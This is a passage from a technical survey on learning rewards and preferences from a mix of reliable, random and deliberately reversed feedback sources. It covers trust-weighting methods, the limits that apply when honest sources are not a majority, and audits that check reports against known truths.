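and training moves trust in the opposite direction to the slope. Suppose the gap is 1 and trust is zero, so the predicted chance is 0.5. An honest expert usually chooses clip *i*, which makes the slope 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and trust rises. A liar usually chooses clip *j*, the slope is +0.5, and trust falls below zero. A coin-tosser does each half the time, so the slopes cancel. If a coin-tosser's trust has drifted up to 1, the prediction is 0.73 and the average slope is +0.23, which brings trust back down. The opposite happens at −1.

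This describes the average step for a fixed reward. In practice, each step uses a small random batch and the reward changes, so the trust given to a source that answers at random is not guaranteed to settle at exactly zero.

### Separate updates for reward and trust

Learning trust and reward together caused practical problems. The formula fixes only their product, so either can grow while the other shrinks. Trust also starts at 0.01, which would leave almost no signal for learning the reward. Hosseini and colleagues apply tanh to each trust weight, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then divide by the largest absolute value among the experts. Every expert then starts with an effective trust of 1, and the most trusted or most distrusted expert always has a value of 1 or −1.

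That leaves experts who answer at random with too much influence early on, before their trust has shrunk. TTP therefore gives each expert's contribution to the reward a second weight, equal to the absolute value of the expert's squashed trust divided by the average absolute value across all experts. With squashed trusts of 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and 0, the weights are 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 0. The third expert, a liar, keeps full influence because the negative sign in the formula already reverses its answers.

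With a single combined loss, training could reduce the loss by changing the extra weights instead of improving the predictions. TTP therefore splits the loss in two. The reward update uses the extra weights and treats trust as fixed, while the trust update omits the extra weights and treats the reward gaps as fixed. Both updates happen at every training step.

Hosseini and colleagues tested these additions on a simulated walking robot with five sources of feedback: two reliable experts, two that answered at random and one that lied. The full method reached a return of about 950. Without the extra weights, the return levelled off at about 550 because the random answers still influenced the reward.

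### What agreement can identify

Could two different sets of rewards and trust weights predict exactly the same answers? Hosseini and colleagues prove that they can differ only in limited ways if two conditions hold:

- Comparisons by experts with nonzero trust link all the clips, directly or through other clips.
- Shared comparisons link all those experts, again directly or through other experts, and the two clips in each shared comparison have different rewards.

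Any alternative reward must then have the form $R' = aR + b$, with trust weights $\alpha_k' = \alpha_k / a$. The proof uses the fact that the answers determine only the products $\alpha_k\,\Delta R$. Halving one expert's trust therefore requires doubling the reward gaps on that expert's comparisons. If a second expert judged one of the same pairs, that expert's trust must halve too. Because all the experts are linked, every expert's trust must halve, and because all the clips are linked, the reward gap between any two clips must double.

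Adding the constant *b* to every reward does not change any comparison. Dividing by the largest trust fixes the size of *a*, but not its sign. Rewards of 2 and 1 with trusts of 1, 1, 1 and −1 predict the same answers as rewards of −2 and −1 with trusts of −1, −1, −1 and 1. A robot trained on the second set of rewards would do the opposite of what its designers want. The three agreement equations have the same ambiguity, and the next section proves in general that more answers of the same kind cannot remove it.

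TTP resolves this problem by starting with a reward network that predicts zero for everything and with equal trust in every expert, so the first updates amount to an unweighted vote. If honest experts outnumber liars, the predicted rewards start to shift in the right direction, which increases trust in the honest experts and reinforces the shift.

The theorem does not cover the way Hosseini and colleagues use the method, because their experts label separate sets of pairs and no two experts share a comparison. The experts are connected through a single network that predicts all the rewards, so fitting one expert's answers changes the predictions for the other experts' clips. The researchers acknowledge that this connection helps training but does not prove anything about identifiability.

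### Where the sign flips

To test the starting point on its own, Hosseini and colleagues simulated 500 clips with known rewards, without using a robot. Four experts each compared 256 pairs of clips. The researchers counted a run as correct if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. They did 200 runs for each mixture.

| Experts | Correct when the reward starts at zero | Correct with a large random start |
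|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 coin-tosser | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 liar | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 liars | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable experts and one liar, average trust was about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the liar. With one reliable expert and three liars, the method failed every time. The large random start did better in that case only because the vote did not affect it, and for the same reason it did worse in every other case. A moderate random start, like an ordinary neural network's, still gave the correct sign in at least 92% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered liars.

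The researchers tried all 66 mixtures of reliable experts, liars and coin-tossers in a group of ten. The method found the correct sign in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered liars, in about half when the numbers were equal, and hardly ever when liars outnumbered reliable experts. Coin-tossers barely affected the boundary between success and failure, although a large number of them blurred it. The method therefore needs reliable experts to outnumber liars, but not to be a majority of the whole group.

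A liar with weaker reversed preferences gets a negative trust closer to zero. If an expert switches at random between honesty and lying, trust settles near zero when the expert lies half the time and ends up slightly positive when the expert lies a quarter of the time. These trust values are sensible when the lies are random but, as with any single trust weight, they waste the reliable answers of a "Jekyll & Hyde" evaluator.

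### Simulated teachers and robot tasks

Researchers rarely test these methods on people, because each run needs thousands of comparisons. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, offer simulated teachers instead. They take a task whose true reward is known, hide the reward from the learner, and generate preferences from it. A teacher compares clips of *H* steps by a weighted total

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

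and prefers clip *i* to clip *j* with probability $\sigma(\beta[G_i - G_j])$. A very large β makes the choice certain, and β = 0 makes it random. The benchmark has six teachers:

- *Oracle* always prefers the clip with the higher total.
- *Stoc* chooses with β = 1, so it errs more on close pairs.
- *Mistake* gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the pair.
- *Skip* declines to answer when both clips are poor.
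- *Equal* declares a tie when the totals are close.
- *Myopic* uses γ = 0.9, so a step ten before the end counts only 35% as much as the last one.

Although none of these teachers lies, Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE, then one of the best algorithms for learning from preferences, often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. PEBBLE alternates between improving the robot's behaviour under the current learned reward and updating that reward from new comparisons, so an early error affects which clips the teacher sees next.

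Hosseini and colleagues built TTP on PEBBLE and set β to 1 for reliable experts, 0 for coin-tossers and −1 for liars. They compared it on three tasks with PEBBLE and two more robust methods, RIME and MCP. RIME gives less weight to comparisons that look wrong, while MCP blends comparisons to dilute wrong labels. Three of the four experts were reliable, and each method had ten runs.

With one liar among the feedback sources, PEBBLE and MCP had success rates near zero on a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. TTP succeeded about 85% of the time and RIME about half as often, compared with 100% for a learner given the true reward. On a simulated running cheetah, TTP reached a return of about 800, and RIME, the best of the others, reached 570. TTP also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. The gaps between methods narrowed when a source that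 answered at random replaced the liar.

The fourth task, the walking robot, tested TTP with different groups of five experts and different numbers of comparisons, but not against these rivals. With 500 comparisons, two reliable experts and three coin-tossers produced a return of 263. Replacing one coin-tosser with a liar raised the return to 533, because a consistent liar supplies information that a coin-tosser does not. The liar helped in three of the four such pairings, but with only five runs each, and the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

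These results show that inverting a liar's answers can work inside a full learning loop. They are weaker evidence that TTP outperforms other methods, because RIME and MCP were not designed for sources that lie consistently. A fairer comparison is with a learner that uses the same reward network and Crowd-BT's formula, which can also represent liars. On the walking task, that learner improved more slowly and reached about 850, against TTP's 950, before dropping to about 700. This comparison covers only one task and one mixture of experts, and every expert was a program that followed the model's own formula.

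### Suspect labels and suspect sources

RIME, MCP and the trimmed likelihood described earlier assess comparisons one at a time. This works on anonymous data and can catch a careless slip by a good evaluator. But a single label is weak evidence. When the reward gap is 1.10, an honest judge picks the worse option 25% of the time and a consistent liar 75% of the time, so one such choice only triples the odds that the judge is lying. If the same person picks the worse option in eight out of ten such comparisons, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁶, or 729. Rating sources uses this accumulated evidence, provided that people keep the same identities and habits.

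The two approaches can work together. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt Dawid and Skene's procedure to language models. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability *p* of being the better one, and the annotator's reliability is η, the chance that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.25, so the label contradicts the model. The label is still 75% likely to be correct if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but only 33% likely if it is 0.6, in which case training leans towards the opposite label. The annotator's new reliability is the average *w* of their labels.

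Cao and colleagues estimated a reliability for each of 227 annotators in MultiPref, the preference dataset with frequent disagreements. They compared their method with DPO, a common way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A version of Llama 3 trained with their method beat reference answers 41.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for DPO, according to an AI judge that corrects for length. For a Mistral model, the rate was 31.8% with their method and 28.8% with DPO.

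Estimating each annotator's reliability explains only part of such gains. On another dataset, which lacked annotator names, the researchers treated all labels as coming from one person, and the Mistral model still improved from 28.5% to 35.5%. That result depended on starting the reliability estimate at 0.9, since starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave about 31%. The procedure also uses the model's own probabilities as a second vote. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers true reliabilities if those probabilities are already correct, but warn that a badly misaligned model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

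### Several labels per item, or one

Dawid and Skene's procedure compares answers to the same question, so it needs overlapping labels. With 1,000 labels, collecting five per item covers 200 items instead of 1,000. TTP and RE-PO can work with one label per item because the learned reward or the language model connects the items.

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) instead have every user label every pair. They make a table of how often each two users agree and compute its leading eigenvector, the pattern that best explains the whole table. This is the many-user version of solving for *a*, *b* and *c* above. Each user's entry in the eigenvector becomes the weight of that user's vote. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, where most users were wrong 15% to 40% of the time, the weighted vote beat a plain majority in about 90% of cases. It usually reduced the error rate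 by less than four percentage points, and by more when the users differed greatly in skill.

The same weights can reveal a minority with different aims. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 users of a hopping robot, 11 who wanted it to move forward and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in training, a weight of around zero separated the two groups. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups preferred the same clips and their weights no longer differed.

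The trust weights do not distinguish a group that is lying from one that wants something else. If users who prefer jumping made choices that opposed the majority's, TTP would give them a negative weight and reverse their votes. Hosseini and colleagues warn about this and recommend inverting answers only where everyone shares the same goal.

Deep Crowd-BT, introduced by Zhang and Kashima (2021) in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, falls between these designs. It estimates the reliability of each label from who gave it, how others labelled the same pair, and what the current reward model predicts. Zhang and Kashima tested it on four Atari games with 2,500 simulated annotators, who were right 70% of the time on average and labelled at most 20 pairs each. Deep Crowd-BT learned faster than majority voting or a plain Bradley-Terry model on all four games, and its final play was better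 on two.

These methods mostly treat skill as a fixed trait. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) introduces a benchmark in which teachers have specialities, and in its tests the learner is told what each teacher is good at. Learning these specialities from the teachers' answers is harder, because the learner needs a separate track record for each one.

An agent that can choose which teacher to ask can make better use of its questions. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) models this choice as a bandit with hidden rewards. In its example, one lever yields an apple worth 8 and another a banana worth 2, but the agent sees only the fruit, not its value. At each step, the agent can pull a lever or pay a teacher to compare two items. Teachers share the same tastes but differ in their fees and in β, the consistency of their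 choices. The agent plans several steps ahead, weighing what it would learn from an answer against the fee and the reward it would miss by not pulling a lever. In tests on recommending research papers, this approach outperformed methods that asked all their questions in a fixed period at the start.

A less consistent teacher is sometimes better to ask than one who never errs, because the error rate shows how far apart two items are in value, while error-free answers show only their order. The distance matters when choosing between, for example, a lever that always gives a middling item and one that gives the best or the worst item with equal chance. The model does not allow a negative β, so it cannot represent a teacher who lies.

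### Rewarding the majority answer

Since 2025, researchers have also used consensus to train language models without human labels. In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers each question many times, and the most frequent answer serves as the label. *CoRE* (2026) writes the reward as 1 for every attempt that gives this answer and 0 for the rest. The method suits mathematics, where a program can easily tell whether two answers match. *TTRL* reports that it improved even models that had already undergone extensive further training.

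The model is now both the learner and the whole panel of evaluators. Suppose it answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On another, it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 45%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it scores 100% on the first question and 0% on the second, which raises the average to 50%. But the model no longer produces the right answer to the second question, so later votes cannot recover it.

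In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of error in majority votes over a model's own answers. A small sample may miss the model's most common answer, or the most common answer may itself be wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 55% of the time, a vote of nine attempts is right 62% of the time and a vote of 101 about 84%. If the model is right 45% of the time, the same votes are right 38% and 16% of the time. More attempts make the vote more likely to match the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that a learner generally cannot detect a wrong majority without outside supervision, so their method reduces the weight of unstable votes only. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 tests.

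Another response is to weight the votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report that plain voting often causes confirmation bias, and give more weight to answers whose reasoning steps the model was confident about. They also split the attempts into subgroups that vote separately, which keeps more variety. Weighting can select a correct answer that the model gives rarely but confidently. It can't help when the model is confidently wrong, because the confidence comes from the same model as the answers.

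Majority voting fails most clearly when models have to name what is in a picture. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) gives the example of a hummingbird that a model usually calls a "bird", so the vote rewards the vaguer answer. The paper tested two vision-language models on six sets of images that differed from their earlier data. When the models had to produce the name themselves, training on the majority answer made one model less accurate on five of the six sets and the other less accurate on all six. Voting worked on multiple-choice questions, where the prompt lists the candidate answers.

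To address this problem, the same paper adds to the reward a score from a judge trained once on images with known labels. This judge chose better answers than the majority vote on every set of images, even when the models were not trained further.

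## Why agreement is not enough when honest sources are not a majority

TriTrust-PBRL depends on an initial vote among its sources, and when liars outnumbered reliable experts, it nearly always learned the reverse of the true reward. Dawid and Skene's procedure depends on the same kind of vote. No algorithm can fix this, because if at most half the sources are honest, the same reports can come from two situations in which different actions are best.

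### Two worlds with the same reports

Suppose ten sources score two actions, A and B, and the learner sees only their scores. In world 1, A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.3. Four sources are honest, four are mirror-image sources that swap the two values, and two are neutral and score both actions 0.5. In world 2, A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.7. The four sources that were honest in world 1 are now the mirror-image sources, and the four mirror-image sources are now honest.

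| Sources | Score for A | Score for B | Role in world 1 | Role in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Honest | Mirror image |
| 5 to 8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Mirror image | Honest |
| 9 and 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neutral | Neutral |

Every source sends the same scores in both worlds, so the learner behaves the same way in both. If it picks A with probability *p*, it loses 0.4(1 − *p*) per step in world 1 and 0.4*p* in world 2. The two losses add up to 0.4, so one is at least 0.2, and over *T* steps the true regret in that world is at least 0.2*T*. Choosing by coin toss gives a regret of exactly 0.2*T* in both worlds. Collecting more scores doesn't help, because they are also the same in both worlds. Noise doesn't help either, as long as it looks the same for honest and mirror-image sources.

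The argument rests on four premises:

- The learner sees nothing except the reports.
- It cannot rule out either world in advance.
- At least as many dishonest sources as honest ones tell a single consistent story.
- No action is best in both worlds.

The dishonest sources only have to score the actions as honest sources would if a different action were best. They don't need to know the exact truth.

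Assuming an honest majority removes the second premise. With six honest sources and four mirror images, the reports still fit both worlds, but only four sources would be honest in world 2, so the assumption lets the learner rule it out. With fewer honest sources, more worlds can fit the reports. If only two of the ten are honest, the other eight can form four more pairs, each favouring a different action. The learner then faces five possible worlds and, in the worst of them, picks a wrong action at least 80% of the time.

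A compromise can reduce the loss. If a third action is worth 0.6 in both worlds, a learner that always takes it loses 0.1 per step instead of 0.2.

Everitt and colleagues paired worlds in the same way for a single reward signal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does so for a program that marks a model's answers. Swapping which of the accepted answers are correct and which are wrong leaves the program's records unchanged.

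### Reliability matters more than headcount

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) gives a more exact condition for yes-or-no questions on which sources make independent errors. It defines a source's reliability θ as twice its accuracy minus one, as in the earlier algebra for three evaluators, so reversing the sign of every reliability again produces identical answers. The learner can still recover the reliabilities if at least three sources are informative and it knows that the average reliability is positive.

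In the ten-source example the average is zero, but a little skill in the neutral sources would make it positive. Suppose the honest sources have θ = 0.5, the mirror images −0.5 and the other two 0.02. Each of those two then agrees with an honest source on 50.5% of questions and with a mirror image on 49.5%. Seeing this difference clearly for any one pair of sources takes about 10,000 shared questions, and four times as many if the skill is half as large. Bonald and Combes prove a lower bound of the same form, in which the number of questions needed for a similar mixture of sources grows with the inverse square of the total reliability.

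### Shuffled copies and short lists

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) makes the symmetry argument about people rating a large collection of items. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, an adversary can add dishonest raters who copy the reliable ones' ratings but shuffle which item gets which rating. For example, honest raters might give three essays 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, while dishonest raters give them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. Both groups are equally generous and equally consistent, so only someone who rates a few essays independently can tell which group is honest.

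The amount of checking can be small. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so if they make up a share α of all raters, they form a cluster of that size. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, a manager needs to compare at most five clusters with their own ratings.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant extended this idea to other kinds of data. When at least half the data are fake, a learner can use a few verified data points or give several answers. The second approach is called *list-decodable learning*, which Balcan and others introduced in 2008. The learner outputs a short list of hypotheses, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. In the ten-source example, the list has two entries, one for each world.

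*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches why the list of candidate averages can be short. Suppose a share α of the data is honest and normally distributed around an unknown average. A candidate is plausible only if a share α of the data looks like honest data centred on it. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each one's share lies in a region that doesn't overlap with any other candidate's. Each candidate therefore takes up at least α/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/α candidates, or ten when a fifth of the data is honest.

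Greater accuracy requires a much longer list. To get within a distance ε of the true average, the list needs about

$$\exp\!\left(c\,\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

entries, where *c* stands for a constant. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of 10 becomes a list of 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

A list is less useful to an agent than to a statistician because the agent has to act. The agent can go ahead if one action is best, or nearly best, under every entry. In the ten-source example, the two entries lead to opposite actions, and the agent loses as much as before. But the list does reduce how much outside information the agent needs. Charikar and colleagues expect that choosing among *m* entries takes a number of verified points proportional to log *m*, so a list of 10,000 entries would need only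 four times as many as a list of 10.

### The theorem for contextual bandits, and its proof

Ghasemi and Crowley apply the argument to evaluators who are honest on some subjects and not on others. Take any honest share α below one half and any region of contexts, such as political questions, that comes up with probability μ. Their theorem states that two contextual social bandits exist that produce identical reports but have different best actions in that region. If choosing wrongly there costs Δ, any learner without audits has a true regret of at least

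$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\Delta\,\mu\,T$$

in one of the two. With a cost of 0.4, a fifth of questions in the region and 10,000 questions in all, this is 200.

The theorem is correct, but the printed proof doesn't establish it. In the proof's first world, action A is worth ½ + Δ/2 and B is worth ½ − Δ/2, and in the second world the values swap. The adversaries send the same reports in both worlds, namely ½ − Δ/2 for A and ½ + Δ/2 for B. These are the true values in the second world, so there the adversaries are telling the truth. With two honest evaluators, eight adversaries and Δ = 0.4, the scores for A are as follows:

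| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest evaluators | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Eight adversaries | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Two of the ten evaluators dissent in the first world, and none do in the second. A learner that knew these were the only two possible worlds could choose A if anyone dissented and B otherwise, and would lose almost nothing.

Ghasemi and Crowley argue that switching worlds reflects the honest and adversarial scores together and so leaves the overall mixture unchanged. But they hold the adversaries' scores fixed, so only the honest ones change. Even if both changed, eight evaluators would give A 0.3 in one world and 0.7 in the other, and the mixtures would match only if the two blocs were the same size. They also infer that the joint reports match because each evaluator's reports match separately. That doesn't follow, since two evaluators could each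 give 0.7 half the time in both worlds but always agree in one and always disagree in the other.

The mirror-image construction repairs the proof. Two of the eight adversaries report the other world's values, and the remaining six give every action ½. When the world changes, the two honest evaluators and their two mirror images trade roles, and all ten evaluators send the same reports as before. The same construction works for any honest share up to one half, so the adversaries don't need to dominate the reports, as Ghasemi and Crowley suggest, because a bloc as large as the honest one is enough.

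The factor of one quarter comes from an arithmetic error. If the learner picks A with probability *q*, it loses (1 − *q*)Δ in one world and *q*Δ in the other, which average Δ/2. The proof then halves this again without justification. The correct bound is ½ΔμT, or 400 in the example, and a learner that chooses by coin toss attains it.

Ghasemi and Crowley also say the theorem predicts that a learner using the median would do worse than one using the mean, as happened in their simulation. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it sets the same limit for every learner without audits.

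### If the learner knows how many sources are honest

Knowing that exactly four of the ten sources are honest doesn't help in the original example, because four are honest in both worlds. It does help when the vote is more lopsided. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) studies crowds in which a known share α of labellers are always right. If that share is four in ten and seven of ten labellers give the same answer, the answer is correct, because at least one of the seven must be always right. A six-to-four split doesn't show which answer is correct, because the four could be the reliable labellers.

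In general, if a share α of the labellers are reliable, an answer is safe when more than a share 1 − α of all labellers give it. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) allows reliable labellers to err with probability up to η, which raises the threshold to about 1 − (1 − η)α. With α = 0.4 and η = 0.1, the threshold rises from 60% to 64%. Enough liars can keep every question below the threshold, but each disputed question is then a good test of who is lying. Awasthi and colleagues show that when 40% of the labellers are always right, one expert answer to such a question is enough for the learner to succeed.

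### If the liars don't coordinate

Suppose each question has five possible answers. Four of the ten sources are right 90% of the time, and the other six each pick a wrong answer at random. On average, an honest source agrees with each of the other nine 29% of the time, while a liar agrees with each of the others 15% of the time. The honest sources stand out even though they are a minority. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) proves a version of this idea, which it calls the Anna Karenina principle after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike.

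This protection disappears when there are only two possible answers, as in a preference between two options. Six liars who never communicate will always agree on such a question, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Shared mistakes, like those of Kohli's AI judges, also produce agreement without collusion.

Coordinated blocs are easier to detect when their members repeat the same generic statements. In an experiment in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025), a majority rule rated several such sources the most reliable of all, but a *peer prediction* rule, which scores each source by how informative its answers are about other sources' answers, gave them very low ratings. Such rules can compare agreement on the same question with agreement across different questions, and stock replies match equally well in both cases. Mirror-image sources would pass this test because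 their answers vary with the question, as honest answers do.

Paying people for informative answers doesn't remove the symmetry either. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove that a broad class of payment schemes cannot guarantee that honesty pays more than a group agreeing to swap labels, for example by reporting every good meal as bad and every bad meal as good. They think such a swap is unlikely because it would take "extreme coordination". *Carrot and Stick* (2024) points out that prior knowledge can expose it. If we know that nine meals in ten are good and the group calls nine in ten bad, it has probably swapped the labels.

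### If honest sources explain their answers

Asking sources to predict each other's votes can help identify when the majority is wrong. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that a 60% vote for an answer may be evidence against it, if 80% would have chosen it had it been true. Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, proposed by Prelec and others, people therefore also predict how others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. In an example from *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), 60% of people wrongly answer "yes" and expect 90% to say the same. The other 40% answer "no" and expect 60% to say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 78%, above the actual 60%, so the rule correctly picks "no". The rule can correct an honest majority's mistake, but sources that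 mirror honest ones by swapping the answers can swap their predictions too.

An explanation that the learner can check is more powerful. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a learner that must choose the better of two models with help from two rival advisers, one of them honest. In the motivating example, the models predict how proteins interact, and testing a prediction means making the proteins and imaging them. In the simplest version, both advisers report the results for a sample of cases. If they disagree, the learner tests one disputed result itself and relies on the adviser who got it right.

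*Verde* (2025) uses a similar idea to check whether outside servers ran a machine-learning program correctly. If two servers start from the same point and end with different results, their computations must diverge at some step. A referee finds that step by repeatedly halving the range of steps, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps, and then reruns only that step. The final result is correct if even one server is honest. This works because the referee can check a step independently, whereas a judgment about which poem is better has no such step. A mirror-image source can also defend its choice as fluently as an honest one.

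### If the learner sees some of the reward

If the learner sometimes sees the true reward for action A, it can tell the two worlds apart. One exact observation is enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.3. Suppose instead that each observation is a win or a loss, and A wins 70% of the time in world 1 and 30% in world 2. The majority of nine observations then identifies the correct world 90% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so 98% of the time.

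The observations must come from contexts where the two worlds differ. Suppose the evaluators disagree only about politics, which accounts for a fifth of the questions, and the learner sees the true reward on 1% of all questions. Then one question in 500 provides a useful observation, so collecting nine takes about 4,500 questions. Rewards from arithmetic questions don't help with politics unless the learner has reason to believe the same evaluators are honest about both.

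## Checking sources against a few known truths

An *audit* is an occasional check of a report against something known to be true. It can expose a dishonest majority because its result does not depend on how many sources agree. Audits usually take expert time, so a learner can run only a few. It uses them to learn which sources to trust, then relies on those sources for everything else. Charikar and colleagues call this the *semi-verified* model and ask how far a large amount of untrusted data can reduce the need for trusted data.

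### Gold questions

People who hire online workers often hide *gold questions*, whose answers they already know, among the ordinary ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who labels 400 items would get 20. Workers learn to recognise gold questions if they see the same few repeatedly.

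Preferences between AI answers are harder to check because many pairs have no clearly better answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold question must have an answer that is certain and must look like the other questions. If people split evenly on a question, their answers can't be used to tell a careful annotator from one who clicks at random. To find suitable questions, they ran a reward model over six preference datasets and picked the pairs with the most confident predictions. In most of the datasets, human choices matched the model's predictions on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

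They then tested 90 annotators with both these gold questions and explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of check, they compared how accurately people who passed every check and people who failed at least one answered ordinary questions. The gap was larger with the gold questions. An instruction is easy to spot and mainly tests whether somebody is reading.

A bonus for passing weakens the test, because an annotator who is almost sure to pass can reduce their effort until the result is in doubt again. If effort stayed the same, extra gold questions would very quickly remove the element of luck. Liu and colleagues prove that when annotators adjust their effort this way, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where *n* is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little more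 than half.

Somebody also has to supply the right answers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to reject applicants for annotation work on InstructGPT, an early effort to train language models on human feedback, if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This test is sensible if the annotators' job is to apply the researchers' judgment at a larger scale, but it cannot catch mistakes that the researchers also make.

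### Letting a manager's ratings pick the cluster

Gold questions do not suit open-ended work. As Steinhardt and colleagues point out, a request to draw an interesting picture has many equally good answers. In their method, a manager instead rates a few random items after everyone else has finished. The reliable raters, a share α of the total, form one of a few large clusters, and the manager's ratings show which cluster to trust.

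Finding the clusters takes some work, because each person rates only a few items and two raters seldom have one in common. Suppose the manager wants a list of the best items, a share β of the whole collection. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For every rater, fill in a complete list of that person's best items. The lists should fit the ratings people gave, but a few patterns should explain most of them. (A cap on the table's *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values, enforces this.) Reliable raters agree with one another, so their lists come out much alike.
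2. Score each rater's list using the manager's own ratings.
3. Average the best-scoring lists, up to a share α of all raters, and draw the final list from the average.

Every rater's list has the same maximum length. Without that limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would outweigh an honest rater who gave them only to the 10% that deserved them.

With as many items as raters, the method finds a list whose average quality is within ε of the best possible, with 99% probability, if the amounts of work are at least of the order of

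$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4} \text{ ratings per rater} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha\beta\varepsilon} \text{ ratings by the manager.}$$

Neither the manager's workload nor each rater's grows with the number of raters. But if a fifth of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the best tenth of the items, and ε is 0.1, then the manager has to rate about 6,200 items and each rater 12.5 million, leaving out constants. The guarantee doesn't cover smaller collections, because they don't have enough items to rate. Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' workload could be smaller, but that the manager's is already close to the minimum.

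The dishonest raters may collude and may know exactly how the honest raters behave. The honest raters must make independent errors and roughly share the manager's ranking, though some can be harsher than others. *A Data Prism* (2017) proves a similar result for yes-or-no facts, where the number of verified facts needed depends on the required accuracy and the share of reliable workers, but not on the total number of facts.

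### Checking only disputed answers

A learner that chooses which answers to check can work with very few checks. The algorithm in *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* accepts the majority's answer when nearly everyone agrees. Otherwise it queries a trusted expert and drops every worker who got that question wrong.

Suppose a fifth of the workers are always right. At first the algorithm accepts an answer only if at least 95% of a sample of workers give it. Otherwise it asks the expert, whose answer eliminates at least 2.5% of the workers, all of them unreliable. The reliable share α therefore rises to at least α/(1 − α/8), so 1/α falls by at least 0.125 with each check. It starts at 5 and has to reach 1/0.7, or about 1.43. After at most 29 checks, regardless of the number of questions, reliable workers make up 70% of those left, and a majority vote is enough from then on.

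A liar can survive only by answering correctly whenever the vote would otherwise be close, which is as useful to the learner as honesty would be. Reliable workers can make mistakes, but their error rate must stay below α/16, or 1.25% in this example. That is hard for human judges, who often contradict themselves when they rate the same material twice.

### Epistemic Source Alignment

These methods sort the workers before anyone uses the result, but a reinforcement learner has to judge its evaluators while acting on their reports. In their paper on objective decoupling, Ghasemi and Crowley propose a method for this called *Epistemic Source Alignment* (ESA). It relies on axioms, their term for sparse, checkable truths such as a safety rule, a physical constant or a logical fact.

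Every evaluator starts with the same trust weight. At each step the agent acts and receives a score $y_m$ from each evaluator *m*. With probability *p* it also carries out an audit, which returns a value *z* for the same action, and it multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks with the evaluator's error:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \, e^{-\eta\,|y_m - z|}$$

The trust rate η determines how heavily the agent penalizes errors. The agent rescales the weights to sum to 1, uses them to average the scores, and passes the average to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward. The audit value itself is not part of the reward.

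Suppose there are eight biased evaluators and two honest ones, η is 0.5, and a biased evaluator's error in each audit exceeds an honest one's by 1. Each audit then multiplies the ratio of biased to honest weight by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61.

| Audits | Steps, if p = 0.1 | Ratio of biased to honest weight | Biased share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 6 | 60 | 0.20 | 17% |
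| 12 | 120 | 0.01 | 1% |

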